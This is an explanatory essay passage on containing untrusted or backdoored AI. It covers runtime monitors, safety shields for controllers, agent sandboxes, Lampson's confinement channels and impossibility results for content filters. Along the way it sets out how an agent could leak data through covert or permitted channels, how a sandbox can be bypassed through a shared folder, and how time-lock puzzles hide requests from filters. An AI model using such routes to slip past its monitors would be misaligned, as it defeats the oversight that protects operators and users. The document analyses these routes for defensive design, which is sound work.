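The program can list the contents of the folder that holds the secret file. Deciding whether the file's presence affects the program means comparing its behaviour with and without the file, which is as hard as deciding whether two programs are equivalent. A rewriter avoids having to decide this by removing the file from every listing. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others behave as if it did not exist.

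Even where monitoring works, it usually slows a program down, and it may stop a job halfway through, leaving someone to undo the finished part. It can also detect a problem too late. Hamlen and colleagues describe a program that signals that it has finished with a shared resource, which the system then gives to another program. If the first program uses the resource again, the monitor detects the violation only when both programs already have access.

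### A loan model with limited powers

A classifier's output does nothing until other software acts on it, and the bank controls that software. The three-node loan network wrongly approves the form (0, 1, 1), where the income is too low (x₁ = 0) and the trigger is present. If the payment software releases money only when the network approves and x₁ is 1, no trigger can get money released to an applicant whose income is too low, whichever network the supplier delivers.

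In this example the check makes the network redundant, because income alone settles the correct decision. A real model also weighs factors for which the bank has no exact rule, but the bank can still cap its losses. If the software can issue at most 50 loans a day, of at most 10,000 each, without a human signature, someone with the secret key can take at most 500,000 a day. This limit holds for a trigger of any size, whereas smoothing protects only against small ones. But the cap does not make any single decision correct, and an attacker could take the full amount every day until someone noticed.

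### Controllers with a safe fallback

Checking one step at a time is not enough for a moving vehicle, because a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor, called a shield, that accounts for later steps. Its designers compute it in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. To do this, they find the states from which a controller can stay safe forever, even if the environment makes the worst possible move at every turn. The shield replaces an action only if that action could lead out of those states.

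*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) uses the example of a car near a wall, where being parked is safe but driving fast is lethal. In a small version of this example, a neural network may change the car's speed by at most 1 at each step, and the car then moves forward as many cells as its new speed. It crashes if its distance from the wall reaches 0. Suppose the car is 10 cells from the wall and its speed is 4.

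| New speed | New distance | Cells needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2 + 1 = 3 | allows |
| 4 | 6 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | blocks |
| 5 | 5 | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 | blocks |

The shield makes the car brake immediately, even though it cannot crash on this step. A shield for such a rule has to store earlier positions, because speed cannot be computed from a single position. Cano and colleagues prove that a rule about acceleration requires the last two positions, and that each further derivative requires one more position.

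This shield predicts how the car will move without predicting what the network will choose. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that its guarantee does not depend on how the learning algorithm works, so it should hold just as well for a controller with an undetectable backdoor. The guarantee does depend on the model of the environment, which must allow for everything the real environment can do. A shield designed for dry tarmac, for example, would brake too late on an icy road.

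A simpler design, called Simplex, uses two controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a monitor that hands control to a small, verified controller when relying on the learned one is no longer justified. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) stresses that the system needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, as well as an alarm. A backup is easy to provide for a loan model, which can pass the form to a clerk, but harder for an aircraft, which cannot switch off its controller in mid-air.

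Containment can also cover the inputs that verification cannot clear. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a verifier finds the inputs on which a network provably satisfies the safety rules. The robot then follows the network directly on those inputs, and a shield checks the network's actions on all the others. Inputs that the verifier cannot clear therefore add some computing time but don't have to make the network unusable.

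Shields sometimes fail in tests. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares shielding with its own method, which repairs a controller's safety certificate once for each new obstacle. Over 200 runs per configuration, the shielded system succeeded 97 per cent of the time in one configuration and 99 per cent in another, while the repaired system always succeeded. *Towards Safe World Models* warns against calling a system "safe" without specifying the type of guarantee. A proof about a simplified model, a proof that allows for limited disturbances and a success rate on real hardware are different kinds of evidence.

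### Agents in a sandbox

An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs is especially hard to predict. A sandbox restricts which files, network connections and programs the agent can reach. Schneider describes a form of program rewriting, also called sandboxing, in which a tool adds instructions to a program's machine code before it runs. These instructions check each memory address, so the program cannot access memory outside its own area.

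Nobody can always predict whether the agent in Franco and Gershenson's example will run its dangerous program, but a sandbox can block that program from starting. *Towards Safe World Models* cites ClawKeeper, a protection system for software agents that includes a separate watcher that can intervene. The watcher operates outside the agent's reasoning, so a backdoor in the model's weights does not change the rules the watcher enforces.

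The guarantee is weaker if someone has to judge what an action means. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes agents that propose changes to cloud infrastructure and a gate that every proposal must pass. The gate can guarantee that each change went through the approval procedure, but whether a proposal is a mistake can only be judged probabilistically.

### What the bank has to trust

With a monitor, the bank no longer has to trust the model, but it has to trust other things. Schneider's account implies four requirements:

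- The monitor must see every relevant action.
- The program must not be able to alter the monitor or its records.
- The monitor must be able to stop an action in time.
- The rule must cover every way of causing the harm.

The last requirement is often the hardest. To enforce "send no messages after reading a file", designers have to identify every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may be buried deep in the system. For example, a sandbox might block an agent's network connections but let it write to a shared folder that another program uploads every night.

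These requirements are still easier to check than a network's weights. A monitor is one particular program, which engineers can often verify, as CSER pointed out, and its designers can keep it short and write it to be verified. But the operating system beneath it is much larger, and a shield's model of the environment can be wrong even if the shield's code is correct.

### Leaks through permitted channels

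A perfect monitor still lets permitted actions through, and those actions can carry information. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop the program from passing the data to its owner. A bank that runs a supplier's model is in much the same position. Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three groups:

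- **Storage channels** include files that the owner can read later. File locks also work, because a program can signal a 1 or a 0 by holding a file open or closing it, and another program can read the signal by trying to open the same file.
- **Legitimate channels** include the bill for the service, since the program could encode data in the amount.
- **Covert channels** were never meant for communication. A program can alternate between heavy and light use of the machine, for instance, and another program can observe the slowdowns.

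Lampson writes that confinement is a constraint one can impose on a program when it runs, rather than an intrinsic property of the program. The customer therefore does not have to analyse the program, but the constraint is demanding. The program must keep no memory from one call to the next, and the customer must also confine any untrusted program that the first one calls. The customer must also determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels, which may mean slowing the program down so that its timing reveals nothing.

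A feedforward network with fixed weights meets the condition about memory, because it keeps nothing from one loan form when the next arrives. If the bank controls timing and other side effects, each decision reveals at most one bit about that applicant's form. An agent with memory, however, can spread a message over many actions. If it can choose among eight permitted actions at each step, each choice carries three bits, so 18 choices are enough to transmit a 16-digit card number, and every action the monitor checked would be a permitted one.

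Lampson suggests that a customer who can tolerate some leakage might limit the capacity of covert channels instead of closing them. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 response by Steven Lipner, who concluded that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seems to reduce performance unreasonably. It is often easier to keep the secret away from the program altogether, as the rewriter does with the secret file. For example, an agent can be run without access to a password file, so that it cannot pass the file on.

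### Harm in the meaning of an output

A chatbot's text may itself be harmful, so a filter needs a rule about what the text means. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can enforce such a rule exactly. They first apply Rice's theorem to the programs that a language model can output, but acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly cover real systems, whose outputs and memory are limited.

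Their other theorem does cover outputs of limited length. It assumes that a harmful text is still harmful when encoded if the reader can decode it, and that the model can apply any code the user asks for. Suppose a model has only four possible outputs, A, B, C and D, and D is harmful. A user with a code that swaps A and D can decode A into D, so the filter must block A as well. The same argument applies to B and C. A filter without access to the user's code must therefore block everything or nothing.

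The proof is valid, but its assumptions are very strong. It allows any code, even a table in which "good morning" stands for an entire harmful document. A user who has that table already has the document, so they learn nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues concede that a real attacker would usually need a code they can use without knowing the model's outputs in advance. A filter that also reads the prompt may detect a request to encode the answer. They respond that predicting the effect of arbitrary instructions in a prompt is also undecidable.

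Glukhov and colleagues do describe an exception, which is to allow only outputs from a list approved in advance. A classifier that can answer only "approve" or "refuse" works this way, but a chatbot restricted like this would lose most of its usefulness. Even this restriction may not be enough, since a user can request harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. A filter that checks each answer separately cannot detect this. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary security measures, such as controlling access to the model and monitoring its use.

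*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) relies on cryptography instead of undecidability. Its main theorem, about filters that inspect prompts, assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that are quick to create but take a long computation to open. The paper constructs a model that has time to open a request hidden in such a puzzle, while a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Two other versions cover every polynomial-time filter under weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they require the model to cooperate with the malicious user. Another theorem extends the result to some filters that can reword prompts as well as reject them.

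Their theorem about output filters holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. For every language model M, there is a model M′ with a similar running time, and a standard of harm by which the outputs of M′ are harmful, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the outputs of M′ from those of M. Neither the models nor the filter has direct access to the standard of harm.

Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that no way of filtering works for every model and every standard of harm. This is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. They admit that the model built for their main theorem may behave in contrived ways, and in their theorem on output filters they choose the standard of harm to suit the construction. But they argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes turn into real attacks, as in 2016, when someone exploited a seemingly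 theoretical flaw in Ethereum contracts to steal over 60 million dollars. That is a good reason not to rely on a prompt filter if the model's supplier may want to defeat it. They also point out that output filters are trivial to build when harmful outputs are easy to recognise, so their results do not affect a ban on writing outside a folder or a cap on daily payments.

### Is containment impossible?

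A monitor can enforce a rule without predicting harm. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that nobody can contain a superintelligence, but their definition of containment requires that prediction.

Their own program HaltHarm, for example, does its harm through an explicit operation, HarmHumans(). A monitor that blocks this operation contains HaltHarm completely, whether or not the Turing machine inside it ever halts.

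This does not show that anyone could contain a superintelligence in practice, because real harm seldom comes as a single labelled operation. The same advice or design may be useful or dangerous depending on what people do with it. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people could isolate a superintelligence completely, for example in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, but object that this would mean giving up its benefits. They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that even minimal communication would leave some risk. Cohen (1987) likewise concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy against viruses at the time. These are serious objections to relying on containment for a very capable and general system, but they concern what people might do with its outputs, and we can't use the halting problem to estimate that risk.
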